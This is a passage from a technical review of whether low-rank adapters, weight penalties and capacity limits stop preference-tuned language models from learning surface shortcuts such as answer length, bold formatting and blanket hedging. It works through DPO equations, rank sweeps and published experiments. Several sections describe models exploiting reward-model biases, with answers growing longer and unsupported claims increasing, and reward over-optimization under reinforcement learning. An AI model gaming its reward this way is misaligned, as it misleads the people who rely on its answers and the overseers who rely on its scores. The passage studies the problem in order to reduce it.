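Marty and colleagues vary the amount of data but do not limit the rule's length. Adding a limit extends their account in a way their experiments do not test. Suppose training cannot produce a rule longer than 2,000 bits. The learner still switches from the shortcut to the intended rule at 12,500 examples, but it never switches to the environment-specific rule, which is too long. With a limit of 500 bits, only the shortcut fits, and the learner keeps it however much data it sees.

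A penalty on the length of the rule works differently from a cap. If every bit of the rule counts double, the switches move to 25,000 and 400,000 examples, as if the learner had half as much data. The penalty can therefore help or harm, depending on the size of the dataset. With 300,000 examples it brings back the intended rule, but with 20,000 it brings back the shortcut.

It is hard to say where real restrictions fall on this scale. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) roughly estimates a model's description length as proportional to its number of weights times the bits used to store each one. The rank-8 adapter described earlier has 65,536 weights, or about a million bits at 16 bits each. The 30,847 judgments in MultiPref carry at most one bit each. By this count, the adapter could store every label 34 times over, and even a rank-one adapter could store them four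 times.

However, training may not be able to use all that capacity. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) reports that lower-rank adapters could not fully memorize noisy labels, so the effective cap is lower than the raw count suggests. A cap that prevents some memorization may still leave too little capacity to learn the intended rule.

### What a penalty on the weights does

A penalty on the size of the weight change favours a different kind of simple feature, one that can alter the model's output with only a small change in the weights.

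The simplified DPO model from the previous section shows how. Moya and colleagues found that its weights settle where Σθ = (2/β)μ. Set β to 1 and add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the change from the reference weights. This adds λθ to the gradient, and the equilibrium becomes

(Σ + 4λI)θ = 2μ

where I is the identity matrix. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight is just 2 × mean/(second moment + 4λ). The mean is the average amount by which winners exceed losers on that feature, and the second moment is the average squared difference.

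Suppose the difference between two answers has a mean of 0.05 and a second moment of 0.25 for the intended feature, and a mean of 0.2 and a second moment of 4 for length. The typical difference, which is the square root of the second moment, is then 0.5 for the intended feature and 2 for length. Each mean is a tenth of the typical difference, so the two features predict the labels equally well. The margin is the difference in implicit reward between two answers, and a feature typically contributes its weight times its typical difference to that margin.

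| Feature | Weight without penalty | Typical contribution | Weight at λ = 0.25 | Typical contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Length | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The two features contribute equally without the penalty, but with it, length contributes four times as much as the other feature. If one answer is better and the other is longer, each by a typical amount, the unpenalized model scores them equally and the penalized model scores the longer one higher. The penalty therefore changes how the model ranks answers, as well as shrinking everything it learned.

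The penalty favours length because length varies more. To contribute 0.2, the intended feature needs a weight of 0.4, while length needs only 0.1. The penalty squares the weights, so it is 16 times as large for the intended feature. Swapping the scales reverses the result. If the intended feature has a second moment of 4 and a mean of 0.2, it keeps a contribution of 0.16 while length's contribution falls to 0.04, so the penalty guards well against the shortcut.

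Stopping training early has a similar bias, because the first training step depends only on the features' means. With the original numbers, length contributes 16 times as much as the intended feature after that step. A KL penalty does not share this bias, because it penalizes changes in the output, which do not depend on a feature's scale.

The example assumes that length has the larger scale. In a real language model, this would depend on how strongly the internal states vary with length and with correctness. In experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), classifiers relied more on the feature with the larger scale when two features predicted the label equally well, and sometimes even when that feature predicted the label less well.

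### When the penalty creates the shortcut

In the example above, annotators rewarded length for its own sake. Suppose instead that they care only about the intended feature, and that longer answers tend to be better. As the previous section showed, a model trained without a penalty can then learn to give length no weight.

A penalty can make the model rely more on length than on the intended feature. In this example, the second moments are still 0.25 for the intended feature and 4 for length, the features have a correlation of 0.5, and the true weight on the intended feature is 0.4. At λ = 0, the intended feature contributes 0.2 and length contributes nothing. At λ = 0.25, solving the same equation gives 0.033 for the intended feature and 0.067 for length. The intended feature needs a larger weight than length to make the same contribution, so the penalty restricts it more, and the model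 uses length as a substitute.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general result of this kind for linear regression, where the labels depend only on an intended feature and a surface feature correlates with it. Without a penalty, expected reliance on the surface feature is zero. Adding a penalty creates reliance, which at first grows with the penalty's strength and falls only when the penalty is so strong that the model's outputs shrink towards zero. This fall may not be an improvement, because they measure the absolute amount of reliance, not its share of what the model learns. In the two-feature example, length's share keeps rising as the penalty grows.

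They also prove that, with enough data, the penalty that minimizes error on test data like the training data lies in the range where reliance on the surface feature is still rising, because that feature does help predict such data. A developer who chooses a penalty by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs may likewise be choosing one that increases reliance on length. The result is for regression rather than preference tuning, but the risk comes from using a test set that shares the training set's correlations, which is normal practice in both.

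### Evidence from language models

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test in reward-based tuning, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They used GPT-2, a small model even then, and rewarded it for writing positive text when a prompt contained a target feature and negative text when it didn't. A second, misleading feature appeared along with the target. In one task, the target was a film rating above 6 out of 10 and the misleading feature was the word "review" before the rating. They estimated each feature's description length by training a classifier to detect it.

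When the target feature and the misleading feature always appeared together in training, the tuned model did better on prompts that separated them if the target was relatively easy to detect. The researchers then added counterexamples, which were training prompts that contained the misleading feature without the target. In the task with the easiest target, the model earned high reward on such prompts without training on any counterexamples. Three harder tasks needed counterexamples to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. In the hardest, where the model had to count spaces, it apparently learned from a large share of counterexamples to write negative text whatever the prompt.

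The reward came from a sentiment classifier rather than from preference pairs, and the experiment did not restrict training. The experiment therefore supports the idea that reward-based tuning favours features that are easy to extract, but not the claim that restricting training strengthens this tendency. The coloured-digit results from 2026 are consistent with this experiment, but they too come from small networks, so the size of the effect in current language models is uncertain.

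Two methods for removing shortcuts provide evidence that tightly limited models are especially prone to them, because neither method would make sense otherwise. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a deliberately weak model, which tends to pick up shortcuts, and uses its predictions to steer a stronger model away from them. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) also combines models of different capacity to separate shallow patterns from the rest of a task.

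The weak model must not be too capable. When it had 41.4 million weights, the main model scored 97% on test cases where a common word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, but only 3% on cases where the shortcut gives the right answer, and 28% on ordinary examples. The weak model had probably learned part of the intended task, so the main model learned to avoid that part as well as the shortcut.

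These weak models were small overall and had poorer features than the main model. A low-rank adapter on a strong language model can still use the strong model's features, so it won't necessarily behave like a small model. If correctness is already easy to read from those features, even a tightly limited adapter may still be able to learn to use it.

### Does a larger model rely more on shortcuts?

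One well-known result seems to favour smaller models. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of many sizes on data where a cue usually agreed with the label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label was blond hair and the cue was gender. In Waterbirds, the label was the type of bird and the cue was the background. They gave extra weight to rare groups, such as blond men, so that every group counted equally in training, and then measured worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group.

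On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training example exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data. The Waterbirds test more closely resembles a restricted update, because the pretrained network stayed frozen and only the classifier on top changed in size.

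Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by memorization. A large model can follow the cue on most examples and memorize the exceptions. A small model cannot memorize them, and errors on them carry extra weight, so it has to find a feature that works for every group. Group size also matters. When the researchers instead discarded examples until all groups were equally large, a large model trained on the remaining 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of only 15.1%.

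Small models lost their advantage without the extra weighting. Worst-group error was then above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every size, and a strong penalty on the model's weights did not help. Ordinary preference tuning is closer to this case, because it gives no extra weight to pairs where the cue points the wrong way. It may also stop after a single pass through the data, well before the model has memorized the exceptions. The 2020 result is therefore weak support for limiting trainable capacity during preference tuning, unless the developer also reweights the pairs.

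Later work narrows the result further. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models without reweighting and found that larger models never did worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language task, but larger models trained from scratch did not. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) finds that a larger model can harm worst-group accuracy in some cases, but generally helps when combined with suitable pretraining and balanced classes.

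The description-length account offers one explanation, which is that a larger pretrained model may already represent the intended feature well and so need fewer bits to learn the intended rule. This would also fit Rafailov and colleagues' (2024) finding that length accounts for more of the implicit reward in smaller language models.

Adding trainable weights does not necessarily make a model favour more complicated rules, either. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that when two-layer networks start from small weights, the features they learn early cluster around a few directions that do not depend on the network's width. Bombari and Mondelli show that a very wide network with random, frozen features behaves like a linear regression with a weight penalty, even when trained without one. Full fine-tuning can therefore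 also favour simple rules, and the number of weights is a poor guide to how strongly it does so.

### Length, formatting, hedging and annotator noise

Surface cues are not always simple, so each one needs its own assessment. In one Waterbirds experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the network at first learned a label based only on the background more slowly than the true label, although it learned another shortcut label faster.

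Length is very probably a simple shortcut, since the model only has to become less likely to end its text. Such a rule can be worth learning even when the labels favour length only slightly, because it beats guessing if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves in encoding the labels. Always picking the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, which saves about 0.009 bits per label compared with guessing, or 184 bits in all. In the RLCD data, it agrees with 63.1% of the labels and saves about 2,000 bits.

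Formatting rules also take few bits to learn. Zhang and colleagues needed at most about 500 added pairs to give a reward model a strong preference for bold text. Each label carries about one bit for a model that starts out nearly undecided, so by the learning-speed measure this rule took at most roughly 500 bits, though a model might learn it more slowly from messier data.

A blanket penalty on hedging also looks simple, though there is less evidence for this. The model only has to recognize familiar phrases, as the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested apparently did. Hedging when the answer is likely to be wrong is much harder, because the model must estimate whether the answer is correct. Similarly, using a list only when it helps the reader is harder than always using one. A tight limit could therefore preserve the crude habit and prevent the model from learning when the habit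 is appropriate.

Memorized annotator noise is a complicated shortcut. If an annotator clicked the wrong answer by accident, no general rule predicts that label, so the model has to store something about that particular pair. The capacity needed grows with the number of such labels, whereas a length rule needs the same capacity for a thousand pairs as for a million. It would also be complicated, much like the watermark rule, for the model to infer from a prompt's topic or wording which group of annotators judged it and then apply that group's tastes. A limit on capacity could plausibly block both shortcuts while leaving room for a preference for correct answers, but a limit tight enough to block a general preference for long answers would probably block the preference for correct answers first.

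## Low-rank adapters in preference tuning

Many developers use low-rank adapters for preference tuning, but few have compared them with full fine-tuning while also measuring a surface cue. Two teams made this comparison using answer length, one with reinforcement learning in 2023 and the other with DPO in 2025. In both cases, models tuned through adapters wrote shorter answers than fully fine-tuned ones, but it is much less clear that the low rank was the reason.

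### Reinforcement learning with rank-8 adapters

Sun and colleagues worked with LLaMA 7B, a model from early 2023. They took a supervised model and a reward model from AlpacaFarm, an open platform for preference-tuning experiments, whose developers had trained the reward model on human judgments for 10,000 instructions. They then ran the reinforcement learning stage, using PPO on another 20,000 instructions. Their adapters had rank 8 and were applied only to the projection matrices of the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They trained 16.7 million weights, about 0.2% of the model's total.

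The fully fine-tuned model was a checkpoint that AlpacaFarm's developers had already released. A pool of language-model judges compared each tested model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Each tested model also wrote biographies of 183 people, and an automatic checker split every biography into claims and looked for evidence for each.

| Model | Win rate | Tokens per biography | Share of length growth removed | Claims per biography | Claims with support |
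|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 121.1 | – | 19.3 | 39.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7% | 247.9 | 0% | 37.1 | 34.5% |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 170.8 | 61% | 26.7 | 39.4% |
| LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% | 199.1 | 38% | 30.7 | 38.2% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 217.5 | 24% | 33.9 | 38.4% |

Full fine-tuning added 126.8 tokens to the average biography. LoRA alone added 96.4, or 24% less, and LoRA with a KL penalty added 49.7, or 61% less. The fully fine-tuned model is the released checkpoint, which was also trained with a KL penalty, so only the 61% figure compares two models with the same kind of penalty. The LoRA model behind the 24% figure had no penalty.

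The cleanest comparison in the experiment is between the LoRA adapter runs, which share their code and number of steps. Removing the KL penalty barely changed the win rate but almost doubled the growth in response length, from 49.7 tokens to 96.4.

Their measurements of drift support the same conclusion. By step 180, KL divergence from the reference was about six times as large without a penalty as with the standard one. In a deliberately extreme run, the team rewarded the model for moving away from the reference, and the reward model's scores levelled off or fell once the divergence passed about 0.16 per token. So a rank-8 adapter left plenty of freedom to over-optimize. Length rose until about step 100 and then mostly levelled off or dropped, although the models kept drifting and their win rates eventually fell.

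The number of claims grew almost in proportion to the length of the biographies, which had one claim for every 6.3 tokens before reinforcement learning and one for every 6.7 after full fine-tuning. Multiplying the number of claims by the share with support gives roughly 8 supported claims per biography before tuning and 13 after either full fine-tuning or LoRA alone. Unsupported claims rose from about 12 to 24 with full fine-tuning and to 21 with LoRA alone. The longer biographies therefore gave the reader more correct information, but they added even more claims that the checker couldn't support.

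LoRA alone prevented more of the loss in factual precision than of the growth in length. Precision fell by 5.2 points under full fine-tuning and by 1.3 under LoRA without a penalty. This is the experiment's most favourable result for adapters, because the two models wrote biographies of fairly similar length. But 183 biographies is a small sample, and differences of about a point between the adapter runs could easily be chance.

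The gap with full fine-tuning has several possible causes besides the adapter. Another team trained the released full fine-tuning checkpoint in its own setup and chose it by simulated win rate. Sun and colleagues also added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a layer during training to reduce overfitting. Their adapter runs lasted 100 steps, while the released checkpoint had trained for the equivalent of 40. The extra steps probably put the adapters at a disadvantage, since length was still rising at step 40, but steps in two different setups aren't strictly comparable. There is also no full fine-tuning run without a KL penalty, so it remains unclear whether LoRA softens the effect of dropping the penalty.

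The similar win rates are weak evidence that the comparison is matched. The judges were language models, which tend to favour longer answers, and they judged answers to ordinary instructions rather than the biographies. If they did favour length, the adapter's equal win rate with shorter answers would be more impressive, but the experiment has no separate measure of quality to confirm this.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning under DPO

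Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, ran the comparison with DPO on two models from 2023, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. Their main interest was a new restriction called RoPO. It treats each column of a weight matrix as a vector with a size and a direction, and computes the new matrix as

W′ = m · R(W/‖W‖)

where W/‖W‖ holds the frozen directions, m holds the trainable sizes, and R is a trainable rotation. Every column turns together, so the angles between columns never change. A matrix with input size d and output size n needs 3d − 1 + n trainable weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that is 16,383, half as many as a rank-4 adapter. RoPO trains 0.015% of the weights in all.

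The table below gives answer lengths and length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA. Like RoPO, it trains the size of each weight vector directly, but it changes the directions through an ordinary low-rank adapter.

| Method | Mistral 7B: win rate | Mistral 7B: average length | Llama 2 13B: win rate | Llama 2 13B: average length |
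|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 2.5% | 790 | 2.3% | 1,093 |
| Full fine-tuning | 9.7% | 1,347 | 8.0% | 1,379 |
| Rank-4 LoRA | 6.2% | 962 | 5.1% | 1,267 |
| Rank-4 DoRA | 10.0% | 967 | – | – |
| RoPO | 11.4% | 1,042 | 8.9% | 1,336 |

LoRA produced shorter answers than full fine-tuning in both models, but it also gave up about half of the improvement in win rate. On Mistral, it kept 51% of full fine-tuning's gain in win rate and 31% of its growth in length, so the restriction limited length more than quality. On Llama 2, with the same adapter and training data, it kept 49% of the gain and 61% of the growth, so there the restriction held back quality more.

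The DoRA result is better evidence for adapters because it comes close to a matched comparison. On Mistral, DoRA had about the same length-controlled win rate as full fine-tuning, but its answers grew by 177 instead of 557, or 68% less. Holding full fine-tuning closer to the reference by raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 gave a win rate of 8.1% and an average length of 1,194, both worse than DoRA's.

This evidence is limited. It comes from one pair of runs on one older model, and the judge, GPT-4o, may have style preferences that a correction for length doesn't remove. Full fine-tuning could also reach a similar result with a different loss. When Yang and colleagues used a loss that gives less weight to the extra tokens of longer answers, the win rate was 10.8% and the average length was 979.

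A second score in the same experiments, the length-weighted win rate, can overstate how well a restricted model performs. It multiplies the ordinary win rate by the length of GPT-4's answers divided by the length of the model's own. On Mistral, LoRA scores 10.0% and full fine-tuning 10.2%, but undoing the weighting implies that full fine-tuning won about 1.4 times as often. LoRA's score was close because its answers were shorter, although the comparison was supposed to assess length separately.

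Yang and colleagues argue that the long answers arise because DPO pushes weight vectors toward similar directions, which makes the network's representations redundant and damages what it learned earlier. To measure this similarity, they add up the inverse distances between all pairs of normalized weight vectors. In the layers they examined, this sum rose under DPO, more so with a weaker KL constraint, and fell under supervised training.

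The DoRA run doesn't fit this theory well, because DoRA doesn't hold the angles between vectors fixed, yet its answers on Mistral were slightly shorter than RoPO's. Keeping the angles fixed may help quality, since RoPO had the higher win rate, but it doesn't seem necessary for short answers. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the order either, because RoPO trains about half as many as LoRA and gets both a higher win rate and longer answers.

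Two comparisons from 2026 are less informative about surface cues. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) propose a different loss, ADPO. Ordinary DPO applies the logistic function once per pair, to the whole answers. ADPO cuts each answer into pieces and applies the function to every piece, so the model has to favour the winner throughout. They tuned models on grade-school maths problems, where the winner of each pair is a correct solution.

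| Llama 3 8B, grade-school maths accuracy | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.5% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| ADPO | 65.8% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 67.3% |

With DPO, increasing the rank sixteenfold changed accuracy by less than one point. With ADPO, accuracy rose by more than two points between rank 4 and rank 16 but barely improved at higher ranks, and full fine-tuning was no better than rank 16. DPO's full fine-tuning scores match its rank-16 scores to two decimal places on both this test and a harder maths test. This is an odd coincidence, so the ADPO results are safer to rely on.

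Oi and colleagues report answer lengths, but not separately for each rank or for full fine-tuning, so the lengths can't show whether restricting trainable capacity helps. They do show that changing the loss can greatly change answer length even when the rank stays at 16. In the main experiments, which all used adapters, switching from DPO to ADPO raised Gemma 3 12B's average answer length on the harder test from 895 to 2,192, while accuracy rose only from 39.8% to 41.2%. In another pair of runs, on Llama 3 8B, a similar change to a different loss cut the average length from 1,860 to 847 and improved accuracy.

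*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Each preference pair consisted of the right label and the wrong one. After supervised training and then DPO, full fine-tuning reached 90.05% accuracy and a rank-8 adapter reached 88.48%, with one run per setting. This suggests that adapters can lower accuracy on the intended task, at least in a very small model. The experiment doesn't test whether they limit shortcut learning, because the answers were single labels and gave the model no length, formatting or hedging to exploit.

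### Small adapters still learn style

If low rank prevented adapters from learning surface cues, they would have trouble even when those cues were the only thing to learn. Two experiments show what an adapter can learn, although neither includes a full fine-tuning run.

In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) wanted models to write more varied stories without changing their length. A model wrote a five-sentence story containing three given words, then rewrote it to be as different as possible with the same word count. The team labeled the rewrite the winner and the first draft the loser. They kept only pairs in which the rewrite scored higher on both variety and quality and the two stories differed in length by at most five words. In the resulting 3,000 pairs, winners were on average 1.35 words shorter than losers. The team then ran DPO with rank-16 adapters on two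 of the attention projections.

Average story length still rose by 13% to 17%, from 123 to 139 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 74 to 84 for Olmo 2 7B, and from 86 to 101 for Olmo 2 13B. The test used 70 stories per model from only seven prompts, but the increase appeared in all three models, as it did with a version of the filter that takes less compute.

Deshpande and colleagues suspect that their training set contained too many longer pairs. If so, the models learned from the typical length of the stories rather than from any difference between winner and loser. The correlation leakage that Moya and colleagues describe would also fit, since longer stories in these data tended to score lower on variety, although winners were about as long as losers. Whichever explanation is right, matching the lengths and restricting the rank together did not prevent length from changing.

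The same adapters could also learn the opposite habit of writing shorter stories. For comparison, the team built another 3,000 pairs using an existing method that doesn't control length, and the preferred responses averaged about 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. Models tuned on those pairs wrote stories 10% to 16% shorter than before tuning.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, November 2026) uses an even smaller adapter. Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B through rank-8 adapters on the attention projections of only 8 of its 32 layers, which gave 1.57 million trainable weights, or 0.034% of the total. The training set had 549 pairs of answers about company filings. In 171 pairs, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. In the other 378, the answers differed mainly in style. The preferred answers in these style pairs were about 190–226 words long. To make the rejected answers, Yuan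 had another model cut the preferred ones to about 86–100 words and remove their numbers, dates and section references.

Yuan divided each answer's log probability by its number of tokens, because otherwise the style pairs would be "winnable on length alone". Even though Yuan was training so few weights, he changed the loss so that length was no longer an easy way to win, rather than relying on the adapter's small size to prevent that shortcut.

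Even with that correction, the adapter learned to separate winners from losers almost perfectly. The margin, β times the difference in implicit reward per token, reached an average of 6.7 over eight runs, which corresponds to more than 99.8% confidence. It was nearly as large on new pairs as on the training pairs, so the model had learned a general rule rather than just memorizing examples. Most of the margin came from the losers, whose probability fell sharply while that of the winners hardly changed. The margin first passed 1 after 24 to 30 steps of eight pairs each, so the model needed fewer than 250 pairs to start learning the rule.

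The rule may not be a pure shortcut. An answer that keeps its figures and dates is more informative than one that has lost them, so style and content favour the same answer in these pairs. Yuan also didn't measure the length or formatting of free-form answers afterwards. Accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task with no preference pairs, fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. The model mostly chose wrong categories or invented new ones, and didn't lapse into wordy prose, so the style preference hadn't spread to this task in any obvious way. The drop still shows that a model's behaviour can change a lot even when 99.966% of its weights stay frozen.

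### Does an adapter run out of room?

A preference label carries at most one bit, so even a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix could store all of MultiPref's labels, as the previous section showed. The adapters in the last two experiments had more weights and were trained on far fewer labels.

| Setup | Trainable weights | Labels | Weights per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan's adapter | 1.57 million | 549 | about 2,900 |
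| Deshpande and colleagues' adapter on Llama 3.1 8B | about 6.8 million | 3,000 | about 2,300 |
| Rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on MultiPref | about 3 million | 30,847 | about 97 |

Even if a weight could store only one bit, each of these adapters could store all of its labels many times over. The last row is a hypothetical adapter with the lowest possible rank, and filling it would take about three million judgments. Reinforcement learning can score more answers, but the reward model can't provide more information about people's preferences than it learned from their labels. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, those labels contained at most about 10,000 bits, compared with 16.7 million trainable weights.

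*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning in general. Supervised training can teach a model something with every token, but a reward provides roughly one bit for a whole answer. In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each, which yielded about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on that model has three million weights, nearly ten times as many. The company predicted on the same basis that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million scored answers.

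The one-bit limit is less strict for DPO because the answers themselves carry information. DPO can raise the probability of the winning text, so a model may learn how the winners write as well as which answer won. Yuan's loss also included a term that directly trains the model to imitate the winners. Even with this extra information, the adapter would still have enough room. The winning answers in the style pairs total roughly 80,000 words, or 800,000 bits at ten bits a word, which is a high estimate for text that a language model can largely predict. The adapter's weights could hold twice that at one bit each.

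Rank-8 and rank-16 adapters have enough capacity to learn a preference about length and nearly everything else in an ordinary preference dataset. Only a much tighter restriction would leave fewer trainable weights than labels. For example, training a single output row would leave 4,096 weights, fewer than the number of labels in MultiPref.

The arithmetic is incomplete because training may not use all of an adapter's capacity, as the difficulty of memorizing noisy labels suggests. An adapter may also learn some things more slowly than full fine-tuning does, or in a different order. These effects would come from how adapters train and could vary with the learning rate, the length of training and the layers involved, so they are a less dependable guard than a hard limit on what an adapter can store.

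### Rank sweeps on tasks with checkable answers

The most careful comparisons of rank come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, not from preference tuning. The reward is given for correct answers, so annotators' preferences for length or formatting can't bias it. These experiments can therefore show whether low rank limits learning from a reward, but not whether it keeps a model from learning a bias in the reward.

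Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, using adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning, each at a range of learning rates. At its best learning rate, even a rank-1 adapter matched the best accuracy of full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with Qwen3 8B on harder problems, the training curves were almost identical for adapters of different ranks and for full fine-tuning.

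In that experiment, the models' written reasoning also grew longer in a similar way under LoRA and full fine-tuning, as both kinds of model learned to backtrack and check their work. The extra length probably helped here, so it wasn't a shortcut. But the result suggests that when the reward favours longer text, a low-rank adapter with a well-chosen learning rate will learn to produce it about as readily as full fine-tuning does.

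*SRPO* (2026) tested higher ranks in a method where a model reflects on its failed attempts and then learns from its improved ones. Rank-128 adapters trained 1.3% as many weights as full fine-tuning and reached 97.8% of its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The difference is less than one problem. Together with Oi and colleagues' maths results, this suggests that rank often matters little above a low threshold, at least for tasks of this kind.

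Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used a rate 20 times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, so a rate that was far too low probably doesn't explain the shorter answers they reported.

The placement of the adapters also matters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. This held even when the two had about the same number of trainable weights, and in reinforcement learning as well as supervised training. Sun et al. and Yang et al. both put their adapters only in the attention layers, so the shorter answers in their experiments could come from leaving the feed-forward layers frozen. An adapter of the same rank spread over the whole network might make the answers longer again.

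## What low-rank adapters learn less of

Adapters may have led to shorter answers in preference tuning simply because they learn less of everything. Whether learning less helps depends on what they leave out. The evidence on this comes from supervised tuning and classification, where models learn from correct answers or labels rather than preference pairs, so it only indirectly suggests how an adapter would treat a surface cue in preference tuning.

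### Learning less and forgetting less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B (2023) on code and maths, and tuned the learning rate for each method. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. Others used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of maths problems with solutions. The table gives each method's best score on 164 programming problems or a set of grade-school maths problems.

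| Training data | Full fine-tuning | Rank-256 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Programming questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Raw mathematical text | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Maths problems and solutions | 64.2% | 63.4% |

Rank 256 is much higher than most developers use. Lower ranks did much worse on the programming questions. After four passes through the data, rank 16 solved 35.8% of the test problems and rank 64 solved 41.7%. Rank mattered less for the maths problems, where rank 64 reached 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that word problems in English are closer than code to the model's pretraining data.

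Models trained with adapters also lost less of their earlier ability. The team averaged each model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science, all unrelated to the new training. After training on the programming questions, the average was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with a rank-64 adapter. After training on the maths problems, the difference was small, with 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for a rank-256 adapter.

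A model that changes less will forget less, so the team also compared models that did equally well on the new task. On the programming questions, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning and still forgot less. On the maths problems, full fine-tuning had the better balance between learning and forgetting.

These results partly support the worry that a low rank limits learning of the intended feature first. Writing correct programs is hard, and the rank-16 adapter learned much less of it, whereas a rule about length needs very little capacity. But preference data may not require that much new skill. When Biderman and colleagues trained on a general mixture of conversations and other instructions, even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, maths and general knowledge. A typical preference dataset is closer to that mixture than to 20 billion tokens of code, so an ordinary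 adapter might learn nearly all of both the intended feature and the cue.

Adapters also preserved more variety. When the team sampled 50 solutions to each programming problem, full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct solutions than the base model, and LoRA fell in between. This agrees with the suggestion by Sun and colleagues that LoRA may act partly like a KL penalty. For instruction tuning, He and colleagues also cite evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, while full fine-tuning fits the instruction data more closely.

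The size of the gap may depend on how complicated a change the task requires. In the raw-code runs, Biderman and colleagues found that capturing 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning's weight changes required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical adapter ranks. They note that a simpler change might still have solved the task. An adapter's chosen rank is also an imprecise measure of its complexity. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report that trained adapters often use far fewer dimensions than their rank allows.

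The difference between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning can be smaller in newer models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two methods on three models with one to two billion weights, trained on documents about narrow subjects such as cake baking. Both methods left a clear trace of the subject in the models' internal activations, and the trace from full fine-tuning was only slightly stronger. The adapters therefore learned an incidental property of the training data almost as readily as full fine-tuning did.

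### New directions in the weights

If adapters forget less only because they have learned less, stopping full fine-tuning early might do just as well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation on RoBERTa-base, a small 2019 language model. They trained it on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate, then measured how well it still predicted missing words in text like its pretraining data. LoRA forgot less on all six tasks, so learning less can't be the whole explanation.

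The two methods also changed the weights differently. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of a weight matrix detects one direction in the input, v, and writes to one direction in the output, u, with strength σ. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the directions of the strongest pieces in each tuned matrix with those in the original. After full fine-tuning, nearly every strong direction closely resembled an original one. LoRA added strong directions that resembled none of the originals, which they call intruder dimensions. These appeared in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256, but were absent from a maths model trained at rank 2,048.

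To test the intruder dimensions' effect, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 model trained on maths, reducing these to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. When they instead weakened an original direction of similar strength, forgetting got worse. Much of the intruder dimensions' strength was therefore unnecessary for the task and contributed to forgetting.

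It isn't clear whether intruder dimensions carry shortcuts, because Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting, not reliance on a cue. Their method could help test this. If weakening these dimensions in a preference-tuned model shortened its answers without making them less accurate, the model's tendency to write long answers would depend on them more than its accuracy does.

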